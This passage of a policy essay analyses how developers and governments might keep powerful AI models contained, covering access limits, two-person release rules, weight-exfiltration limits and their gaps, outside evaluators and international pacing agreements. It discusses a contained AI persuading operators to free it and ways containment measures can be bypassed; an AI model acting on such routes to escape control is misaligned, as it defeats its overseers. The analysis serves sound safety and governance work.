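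In 1979 the American government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from printing an article by Howard Morland about how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and factory tours. A judge blocked publication for about six months. Then a local newspaper printed a letter by another amateur, Chuck Hansen, that contained similar information. The government dropped its case the next day, and the magazine published the article in November.

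The hydrogen bomb design had been secret for 28 years when Morland's article described it. Other countries had worked it out long before the public learned of it. The Soviet Union tested a similar bomb in 1955, and Britain, China and France had followed by 1968. Yet no private group has built a hydrogen bomb from the article, because the hard part is getting the nuclear material and the factories. Open-weight models are different because the weights are much closer to a finished product than a bomb design is, and anyone with enough computing power can use them straight away.

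Some dangerous technologies have not spread widely. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. In 2026, nine countries have them. This is good evidence that powerful technologies don't always spread to everyone, though limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took treaties, inspections and a shortage of bomb material.

Smallpox is a closer parallel to containment. Since the mid-1980s only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have officially held the virus, and neither is known to have let it out. However, in 2014 workers found forgotten vials in a storeroom near Washington, and two of them contained live virus. Someone might also be able to make smallpox without access to either laboratory. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had built horsepox, a related virus, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000.

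### Secrets that nobody counts

These examples are a biased sample because they can't include systems that have stayed completely secret. Suppose developers withhold 20 dangerous systems, and ten eventually get out or are matched by another system while the other ten do not. If outsiders hear about all ten failures but only two of the successes, they will conclude that withholding fails 83% of the time, when the true rate is 50%.

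In November 2026, any public list of withheld discoveries would have left out the cryptographic ones, even though the companies had been talking to the government about them for months. Companies may have withheld other discoveries, and whole models, without telling anybody. The public knows about OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only because the company had planned to release it and someone asked why it hadn't.

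Announcing a system may help others match it sooner. The announcement shows that the system is possible, often reveals roughly how it works, and gives rivals a target. OpenGPT-2's creators knew what to build because OpenAI had published a paper about GPT-2. The lags in the table may therefore be shorter than they would be for a system kept completely secret.

Some biases make containment look more successful than it is. Spies don't announce successful thefts, so a system that looks well contained may already have been stolen. Containment has also had little time to fail in recent cases. By early December 2026, Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview for eight months, less time than OpenAI took to release GPT-2.

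## Limiting who can release a system

A developer has little control over its rivals, but it decides how many of its own people can release its AI and whose agreement they need. By tightening access, it can weaken two of the argument's premises, that many people have access and that each has a steady chance of releasing the AI.

### Fewer people near the weights

If each holder has an independent 1% chance per year of releasing the AI, cutting the number of holders from ten to three lowers the yearly chance of a release from 9.6% to 3.0%. The hard part is finding all the holders. Engineers who maintain the servers can often copy the weights even if they never use the model, and an administrator who can add names to the access list is a holder too. A short access list also does little good if it doesn't cover every copy. According to the talk *Security*, weights are sometimes still stored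 on researchers' laptops, though the speaker expected developers to confine them to data centres over time.

Guarding the weights also does not protect the know-how used to build an AI. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. A departing employee could help a rival build a similar AI without copying any files.

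### Two people instead of one

A developer can also require two people to approve any release. With ten holders at 1% each, the chance that at least two of them independently want to release the AI in the same year is 100%, minus the chance that nobody does and the chance that exactly one does:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ = 0.43%

That is about 22 times lower than 9.6%. If nothing else changed, a release would become more likely than not after about 162 years, instead of just under seven.

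The rule works only if the computers enforce it, so that one engineer can't act alone, and if the second person reads each proposal carefully. Suppose each of the ten has the same 1% chance of proposing a release in a given year, and a busy colleague approves 30% of proposals without reading them properly. The yearly chance of a release is then about 3%, seven times the ideal figure.

A shared cause does even more damage. Suppose that, on top of each holder's own 1% chance, there is some chance each year of an event that makes all ten willing at once:

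| Yearly chance of a shared cause | Any one can release | Two must agree | Three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 0.43% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 5.4% | 5.0% |

If approvers act independently, requiring two people makes a release 22 times less likely, and adding a third also helps a great deal. With a 5% chance of a shared cause, requiring two people makes a release only 2.6 times less likely, and adding a third achieves almost nothing.

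An order from management is the most obvious shared cause. American nuclear missile crews need two officers to turn their keys together, which stops a single rogue officer from launching. But both officers follow the same chain of command, and the president can order a launch without anyone else's approval. In the same way, a two-person rule protects a company from one bad employee but not from its chief executive, whose staff may approve a release because that is their job.

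An argument that persuades all ten people, or a flawed safety test that they all trust, would have the same effect. A developer can reduce these risks by choosing approvers who rely on different evidence and report to different managers. A second approver adds little protection if they sit in the same meetings and read the same summary as the first.

### Slowing down a copy

A large model's weights take up so much space that a developer can slow their theft by limiting outgoing traffic. If the weights fill two terabytes, a thief sending data at 100 megabytes per second could get them out of the building in under six hours. At a limit of 100 kilobytes per second, the same theft would take about 231 days, which gives the security team plenty of time to notice.

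In May 2025 Anthropic announced limits of this kind, along with a rule that two people must authorise access to weights. But the limits have gaps. A compressed copy a quarter of the size would take only 58 days, and somebody could carry the weights out of the building on a disk. The developer itself also has to move weights quickly whenever it sets up a new data centre, and whoever can approve that transfer can get past the limit.

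### Separating conversation from control

A contained AI can persuade the people who talk to it, so it makes sense for other people to hold the power to release it. An operator who became convinced that the AI deserved freedom would then have to convince a colleague who has never spoken to it.

This separation is incomplete, because the approvers depend on the operators' reports. An operator whom the AI has persuaded may pass on its best arguments, perhaps sincerely. In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues noted that even a containment system's alarms might need to censor the details of what had happened. They also wanted developers to find out where an AI could leave messages for untrained staff. Censoring reports helps protect the approvers from persuasion, but it also makes it harder for them to judge whether the AI is safe.

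Separation is especially awkward inside an AI company. Its engineers may use the newest model all day to write code, including code for the systems that guard its weights. The company could give the people responsible for those systems an older model, but they would work more slowly than their colleagues.

### Vetting and rotating staff

Vetting is meant to lower the chance that any one person with access will cause a release. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists bribery, extortion and planted job candidates among the ways attackers could reach an AI company's secrets. Background checks can catch some planted candidates, and limits on debt or outside business interests can make bribery harder. These measures are much less effective against someone who joins with good intentions and later comes to sympathise with the AI.

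Rotating the people who can release the AI gives it less time to influence any one of them. But because of the unilateralist's curse, each new person adds to the risk that someone wrongly judges it safe.

A project should probably rotate the people who talk to the AI and keep the same approvers. If the operators can't release anything, replacing them often doesn't increase the number of people who have held that power. The approvers need repeated vetting because their circumstances and loyalties can change.

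### Outside users and records

Under staged access, a developer lets a few outsiders use a model before opening it to many. This limits the number of people who can misuse or share the model while the developer is still learning about it. The Mythos Preview breach showed that developers have to count suppliers as well as customers among those people.

Logs of who used the model, changed its permissions or accessed its weights can deter people who expect to be caught. They can't undo publication of the weights, so they work best when copying the weights is slow. A weekly check of the logs would catch a copy that takes 231 days while it was still in progress, but could easily miss one that takes six hours.

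Somebody also has to act on what the logs contain. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble at least three times before the final alarm. Employees may also hide their own mistakes if they could be fired for reporting them. In American aviation, a confidential programme run by NASA partly solves this problem. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to it can usually avoid a penalty. AI developers could offer similar protection for honest errors, but not for theft.

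No measure here is strong enough alone. Babcock and colleagues recommended combining containment tools that work in different ways, so that one flaw wouldn't compromise the whole system. The same reasoning applies to rules that restrict people, provided that no one manager can override them all.

### Five levels of security

The best-known scale for rating how well a model's weights are protected comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published through RAND in 2024. They described 38 ways to steal weights and five kinds of attacker, ranging from an amateur working for a few days to a state that makes the theft a top priority. Each kind of attacker has a matching security level, which a system meets if it can probably stop attackers of that kind.

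| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hackers | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
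| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the leading state hackers | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues thought SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at detailed requirements for data centres, appeared only in 2026.

SL3 matters most for the version of the argument about operators, because it is the lowest level meant to stop insiders. A company at SL2 might keep out most opportunistic criminals but still be unable to stop one of its own engineers from copying the weights.

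Google describes Gemini 2.5 as in line with SL2, but developers otherwise say little about which level they have reached, and the speaker in *Security* could offer only an estimate. Most of what developers publish describes their rules. Google DeepMind is the most explicit about the scale. Its 2025 framework recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or hacking, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. But those recommendations are about future models, and the 2026 version leaves room for weaker security when rivals' security is no better.

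When Anthropic tightened its security in 2025, it aimed to stop most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. In February 2026, when it explained its new policy, it repeated RAND's judgment that SL5 wasn't yet possible. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025 lists protections such as giving staff only the access their jobs require, but it doesn't commit the company to a RAND level.

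The attackers that companies exclude are among the most important. A skilled engineer with legitimate access doesn't need an elaborate hack, and a foreign intelligence service could recruit such an engineer. In 2026, American intelligence officials feared that China might steal the AI companies' work on cryptography, which suggests that the officials didn't expect the companies' defences to stop a determined state.

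Dan Lahav, the head of Irregular, co-wrote the RAND report, according to Irregular's summary of it, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Irregular is also the contractor whose mistakes let three developers' models onto the internet in 2026. Those mistakes didn't expose any weights, but they show that even people who help write security standards can fail at a simpler task.

Nevo argues that market forces alone won't solve the problem, even though companies have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property. A company loses some of its lead if a rival steals its model, but most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

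### Letting outsiders check

Access controls within a company can do little to stop its leaders from releasing a system, because they write the rules and can change them. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices, partly so that the public would not have to take the companies' word about safety.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had "employee-like access". The company explained that it can't publish all its safety evidence because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the six METR team members can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's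 risk assessors.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. Earlier terms let Anthropic block all of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it made no redactions. Anthropic can still remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

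Anthropic soon used that power. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing, but readers had to take much of its reasoning on trust.

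OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In 2025, the company reviewed and approved everything its outside assessors published, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, introduced four assessors: METR; Transluce; Apollo Research, which studies whether AIs scheme against their developers; and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally.

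Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine human control during training, testing or internal use. Apollo considers its right to publicly explain the limits of its work essential (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

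The terms for Transluce have a more serious gap. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about such models, which are the kind most likely to need containment. OpenAI must give the complete findings to a safety committee of its foundation's board, which is better than leaving them with management. But the public could remain unaware of a serious problem until OpenAI released the model, or indefinitely if it never did.

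Sam Altman had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", and critics quickly noticed that the actual access fell short. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complaining that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which is a poor arrangement for a worried employee who doesn't want the company to know. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

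Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects more fundamentally that METR has too few staff, is too close socially to people at AI companies, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. A month later, Anthropic gave METR its publication rights, which answer part of this objection. But the comparison with bank supervisors, which Anthropic's head has used, still overstates METR's power. A bank can't dismiss its regulator, and the regulator can order it to stop doing something, whereas METR can only tell people what Anthropic is doing.

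Another difficulty is that an evaluator may depend on money from the company it evaluates. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. A firm with that much at stake may hesitate to publish something that would end the relationship. Transluce, by contrast, isn't accepting payment from OpenAI for its pilot.

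Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditors have much to verify yet. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standard claims that an outsider could check. This is a fair criticism of attempts to certify a model as safe, but it applies less to simple questions about access, such as whether one engineer acting alone can copy the weights. An outsider with enough access could test that directly.

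Evaluators also gain access to a model, though a developer can let them test it without letting them copy it. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes giving unreleased models codenames such as "playful-panda" and showing their answers only to the researchers working on them. METR (2026) still disclosed two security incidents from spring 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In the other, attackers failed to get internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

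Evaluators reduce the risk of release mainly by making it harder for a company to loosen its containment quietly. That should discourage some bad orders from management. It won't stop a company that is willing to accept the criticism or one that ends its arrangement with the evaluators.

### Does safety require a small elite?

The main objection to limiting access is that it concentrates power. If only a few executives and trusted engineers can use the strongest AI, they may use it for their own benefit, and few other people will be able to notice. Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly worried about their companies' unreleased models in 2026. They could raise those worries because they knew enough about the models. If the companies had limited that knowledge to a dozen loyal people, there might have been no debate.

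One reply is that a company can limit who can release an AI without limiting who can object. Thousands of employees could read the AI's safety test results while only a handful could access its weights. This works well for protecting weights but less well for protecting know-how, because the most useful test results may also help a rival. Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence are an example of this conflict.

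A company could also require two people to approve a release but let any one person block it. That protects dissenters, but it creates the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, because one person's mistake can stop a good release. If releasing an AI would do good, and the benefit is as large as a typical error in judging it, there is an 82% chance that at least one of ten people with the power to block the release will wrongly do so. Managers probably wouldn't tolerate such a rule for long. A right to force a delay and an outside review would be less disruptive and still give a lone objector some influence.

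Another reply is to use outside evaluators, though they currently work on terms the companies chose. None of these replies fully answers the objection. Concentrated access is a real drawback of containment, and it is easier to justify for an AI that might kill millions of people than for one that might write spam. The public also has to trust the people with access to tell them truthfully which kind of AI they have.

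Even perfect internal rules would bind only the company that adopted them. Suppose five developers each have ten people who can release the company's AI on their own, and each person has a 1% chance per year of doing so. The chance that at least one of the five AIs is released within a year is 39.5%. Requiring two people to agree lowers that chance only to 33.4% if just the most careful developer does it, but to 2.1% if all five do.

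## Agreements between developers, and containment for a limited time

One developer can't make its rivals adopt a two-person rule, so someone has to persuade them or a government has to compel them. Another answer to the argument is to accept that containment may eventually fail, and to finish the work that would make a release harmless before containment fails. In the second half of 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies called for a slowdown, partly to gain time for that work.

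### Who wants to slow down

In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), as Stan reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). The signatories, who eventually numbered 1,171, included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research.

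The letter isn't binding, and its signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed it because it would help establish "common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate. That has some value, since a developer that expects its rivals to hold back has less reason to hurry.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the slowdown itself. One reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the other was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents more capable than OpenAI's but no better behaved could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

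The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dissented (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). On 29 September the AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. But *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's essay.

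### A speed limit on AI research

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible American law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh describe its five parts:

- Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or start using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
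- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test frontier models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
- Outside evaluators get roughly the same access as employees.
- After training a much stronger model, a developer has to wait before using it to improve later ones.
- Developers can't train or deploy models above certain levels of capability until safety and security have improved to match.

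Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which Amodei says may grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic's staff can still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait. The company has also put off training its next model from November until at least January, and says it will delay longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by then. It used some of the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

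The mathematician Olle Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down a little when the only safe choice is to stop. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that full recursive self-improvement would need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of ability.

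Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months. The longer total is much closer to the "extra year or two" that Amodei thought in September could greatly reduce the risk. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working during each wait with help from older models.

Amodei acknowledges that a wait as long as a year could use up American developers' whole lead over China's, which is rarely more than six to twelve months. He proposes slowing China as well, by blocking chip exports and remote access to data centres, protecting model weights, and cracking down on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If those measures failed, the waiting period would delay developers in one country and let developers it doesn't cover take the lead.

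Amodei also accepts that the plan can't rest on goodwill, because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. A developer that secretly ignored the rule would gain two or three months of better help with each new model, which matters because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders couldn't see the breach because it would happen on the company's own computers. But hundreds of researchers would probably know which model they were using, and an evaluator who could read the records would have a good chance of discovering the breach. Amodei therefore calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any slowdown.

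### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped the rules to suit itself. He argues that big companies can afford the fixed costs of tests and audits but startups can't. Rules written for a company with one family of models are also a poor fit for the many small custom models that businesses use.

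Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which avoids much of the objection about small custom models. But they could also exempt a developer whose open-weight model is six months behind, even though nobody could reverse its release. Extending the rules to such developers would leave fewer people free to release a dangerous model, but it would also make Sacks's complaint about startups more accurate.

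A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would delay the leader more than its followers, so a leader that only wanted to protect its position wouldn't choose one. The audits fit Sacks's description better.

Sacks thinks Amodei wants too much government involvement, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the voluntary part of the plan has too little. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but is suspicious of Amodei because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares to the public. A newsletter about the article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), also rejects the comparison between METR and bank supervisors, because bank supervisors are backed by government penalties.

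According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause. The European Union's stricter liability rules, which cover software, take effect on 9 December 2026. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful about ordinary harm, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that liability is vital but isn't enough on its own.

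Politics may matter more than these arguments. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation, and doubted that Congress would have the votes to override a veto.

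### What current laws cover

The government's power to block internal training and use would change containment the most, because current laws have few rules for models that a company does not release.

California's SB 53 goes furthest. It requires large developers to explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and to send the state risk summaries about every three months. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, but the law doesn't let it stop a company from using a dangerous model. New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely and takes effect in January 2027.

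The EU's AI Act mostly applies once a company puts a model on the European market. Its introductory notes exclude a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes code for a company's products might or might not meet these conditions. Kwon and Casper list such unclear scope among the gaps that could let internal systems escape oversight. China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt companies that don't offer the technology to the public.

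A company can therefore connect its most dangerous model to its own research systems without permission from any of these governments. California would learn something about the risk, but perhaps only months later.

### Making each model public first

Under Patel's condition, a company would have to make a model public before using it to build a stronger one, so the private wait would become at least 90 days of public use. The public version could have filters against misuse and refuse to help with advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to get ahead during the wait. For example, Anthropic could have used Mythos for its own AI research only if Fable, the restricted version, had also been public.

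This condition is easier to check than a private waiting period, because anyone can see whether a company has released a model. It's harder to check whether the public model is the same as the internal one. A company could release a weaker version, call it the same model and keep the better one for research. It would gain a lead that only insiders would know about.

The condition also works against containment. Today, a developer that isn't sure its newest model is safe for the public can hold it back and still use it for research. Under Patel's rule, holding the model back would also delay the next one, so the developer would have another reason to decide it is safe enough to release. Patel would probably reply that a model of doubtful safety shouldn't be building its successor anyway. That is a good reply for a developer that obeys the spirit of the rule, but the developer would still be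 judging its own model with a great deal of money at stake.

### Agreements between countries

An American law can't bind a developer that works entirely in China. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial uses of AI. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, endorsed the call.

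The G20 includes the home countries of most leading developers, but its members usually make political promises rather than binding law. A government that broke the compact might risk little more than embarrassment. The United States and China have also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help each country respond to a release in the other but wouldn't prevent one.

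OpenAI's leaders want shared limits on how far AI can surpass humans, under which companies must prove their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. They warn that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far enough beyond their understanding.

Others want to ban the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. More than 100,000 people have signed a call for such a ban, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. The statement doesn't include a plan for enforcement. A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty with enforcement measures. It would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth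 of what outsiders estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4. Countries would move large groups of AI chips into sites that inspectors could monitor.

A ban on building superintelligence removes the argument's first premise in that case, because an AI has to exist before anyone can release it. Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding a large secret project, because few companies make advanced chips and big data centres use enormous amounts of electricity. But better training methods can produce the same ability with fewer chips, so the draft treaty also restricts research, which is much harder to inspect. A successful cheat would also gain more than under a speed limit, since it might end up with the only superintelligence.

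In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states may restrain each other without a treaty. If one country seemed close to building an AI that could let it dominate other countries, a rival could sabotage its training runs with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and expect the threat to discourage countries from trying to get decisively ahead.

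That threat works only if countries can see what their rivals are doing. The security that stops a foreign state from stealing an AI's weights also makes it harder for that state to learn how capable the AI is, so the state might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Threatening a giant data centre also does little to discourage a startup from publishing its weights or an engineer from copying a file.

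| Proposal | Who it binds | Who could see a breach | What a lone defector gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period in American law | Frontier developers under American law | Evaluators and employees | Two or three months of better AI help per model |
| Patel's condition | The same developers | Anyone, unless the public model is a weaker version | A hidden lead |
| Manchester Compact | Governments that sign it | Depends on what they agree to disclose | Whatever its rivals give up, at little cost |
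| Ban on superintelligence | Countries that join | Inspectors, if the project is large | Perhaps the only superintelligence |
| Deterrence between states | Countries that fear sabotage | Foreign spies | Dominance, if the project stays hidden |

An agreement can work even if a breach might succeed. In the earlier example of two developers that have each contained an AI, suppose the enmity between them, e, is 0.4. If both wait a year, each can expect a result worth 0.76, where 1 is the value of its own success. If one releases its AI today while the other waits, it can expect 0.80. A penalty worth more than 0.04 would therefore make waiting the better choice. If inspectors would catch only half of all breaches, the penalty would have to be worth more than 0.08.

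These modest penalties deter a developer only if it trusts its rival to wait. If it is sure that its rival will release today, it can expect 0.64 from releasing too and 0.48 from waiting. The penalty would then have to exceed 0.16, even if inspectors caught every breach. An agreement therefore needs both penalties for breaking it and some way to assure developers that their rivals will keep it.

### Sole use of a contained AI

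Some people never expected containment to last. The commenter who replied to Sotala in 2018 said that letting several organisations have a question-answering AI for long would be a "world-ending failure". The plan was therefore for one group to have the only such AI and use it to save the world within about six months.

Supporters of containment for a limited time accept most of the argument that someone will eventually release a contained AI, and they aim to finish their work before that happens. But American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so no company can count on being the only one with such an AI for six months. A leading company could get that long only if its rivals agreed to stop or someone made them stop.

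The plan also gives one project enormous power, which is why the commenter thought researchers avoided describing it in public. How serious this worry is depends on what the project does with its six months. If it develops vaccines, repairs software and publishes a reliable way to make AI safe, other people can decide what to do with the results. If it uses its AI to stop anyone else from building one, it has to watch and control what the rest of the world does. Its promise to give up that power afterwards would be very hard to enforce.

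Rivals may not wait to find out which of these the project intends. A government that expects a foreign company to control the world in six months has a strong reason to steal the AI, build its own or attack the project. The plan therefore works best if the project can convince others that it won't dominate them, perhaps by letting them inspect its work. But letting in inspectors from several countries would give more people access.

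### How long containment has to last

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone with access releases an AI. The probability that containment lasts two years is then 0.9², or 81%, and the probability that it lasts twenty years is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

| Yearly chance of a release | Holds for 6 months | 2 years | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99% | 96% | 90% | 67% |
| 10% | 95% | 81% | 59% | 12% |
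| 30% | 84% | 49% | 17% | Under 0.1% |

Quite poor containment can be enough for a developer that needs it for six months, but even good containment can't be relied on for twenty years. The argument that someone will eventually release a contained AI is therefore a much weaker objection to a plan that ends soon. But somebody has to say what the plan will achieve by then, and an AI company can always call its containment temporary without ever naming the work that would end it.

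How long the work takes is uncertain too. Suppose a release comes after ten years on average, the work takes five years on average, and neither becomes more or less likely as time passes. The chance that the work finishes first is (1/5) ÷ (1/5 + 1/10), or 67%. Halving the rate of release raises this to 80%, and so does doubling the speed of the work. If the work takes twenty years on average, the chance is only 33%, and either improvement raises it to 50%. On these assumptions, spending on security and spending on research help equally if the same money could halve the rate of release or double the speed of the work. Real research progresses less randomly than this, so a team that has solved most of the problem is more likely to finish first than the formula suggests.

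### What has to be finished

For misuse, the work is mainly to prepare defences. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the time available for this an "adaptation buffer". It starts when the first developer reaches a dangerous capability and ends when that capability is widely available. The first developer spends a great deal to reach it, but better chips and methods then make it cheaper. Toner argues that stopping its spread for good would take increasingly intrusive control over computers, so governments should concentrate on using the buffer well.

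For hacking, the buffer may be only four to seven months, which was AISI's July estimate of how far open-weight models lagged. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview used a similar period well, but other defences take longer. Scientists took about eleven months to get from the Covid-19 virus's genetic sequence to the first fully tested vaccine authorised by a Western government, and vaccinating people took governments many more months. The American standards agency plans to phase out today's vulnerable encryption methods by 2035.

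A few months are therefore enough for some repairs, but not for developing a new vaccine or changing encryption worldwide. Governments can start slow work before the buffer begins, for example by requiring DNA manufacturers to check orders for dangerous sequences. They can use the buffer itself only if they know it has begun. A developer that keeps a dangerous capability secret for four months may use up most of the buffer before any outside defender starts work. Promptly telling a few trusted defenders could help more than slightly longer containment.

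An adaptation buffer offers less protection against an AI that pursues its own goals. Defenders can repair a known flaw in a web browser, but they can't prepare for every plan that an AI more capable than they are might think of. They would need to use the time to solve alignment, which means finding a way to make AIs pursue the goals people intend and to check that it has worked. The contained AI could help with this research, but people would then have to judge the work of an AI they don't trust, and a subtle mistake could be disastrous.

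People disagree widely about how long alignment will take. Amodei argues that extra time would have helped little in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. Researchers can now study these problems directly in real models. This is a good argument that extra time is more useful than it used to be, but it doesn't show that a year or two would be enough. Amodei's company, Anthropic, would also find it easier to sell its products if a year or two were enough.

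Sacks sees less reason to wait. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he suggested that fears of AI harming people were overblown and "becoming a panic". But Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate". Yudkowsky and Soares think researchers are nowhere near a solution and want governments to halt the work.

The risk of failure adds up over the years for a halt as it does for containment, because a treaty can also collapse. If the treaty has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 12% chance of lasting twenty years. Governments would have to keep the yearly risk below about 3.4% to give it an even chance of lasting that long.
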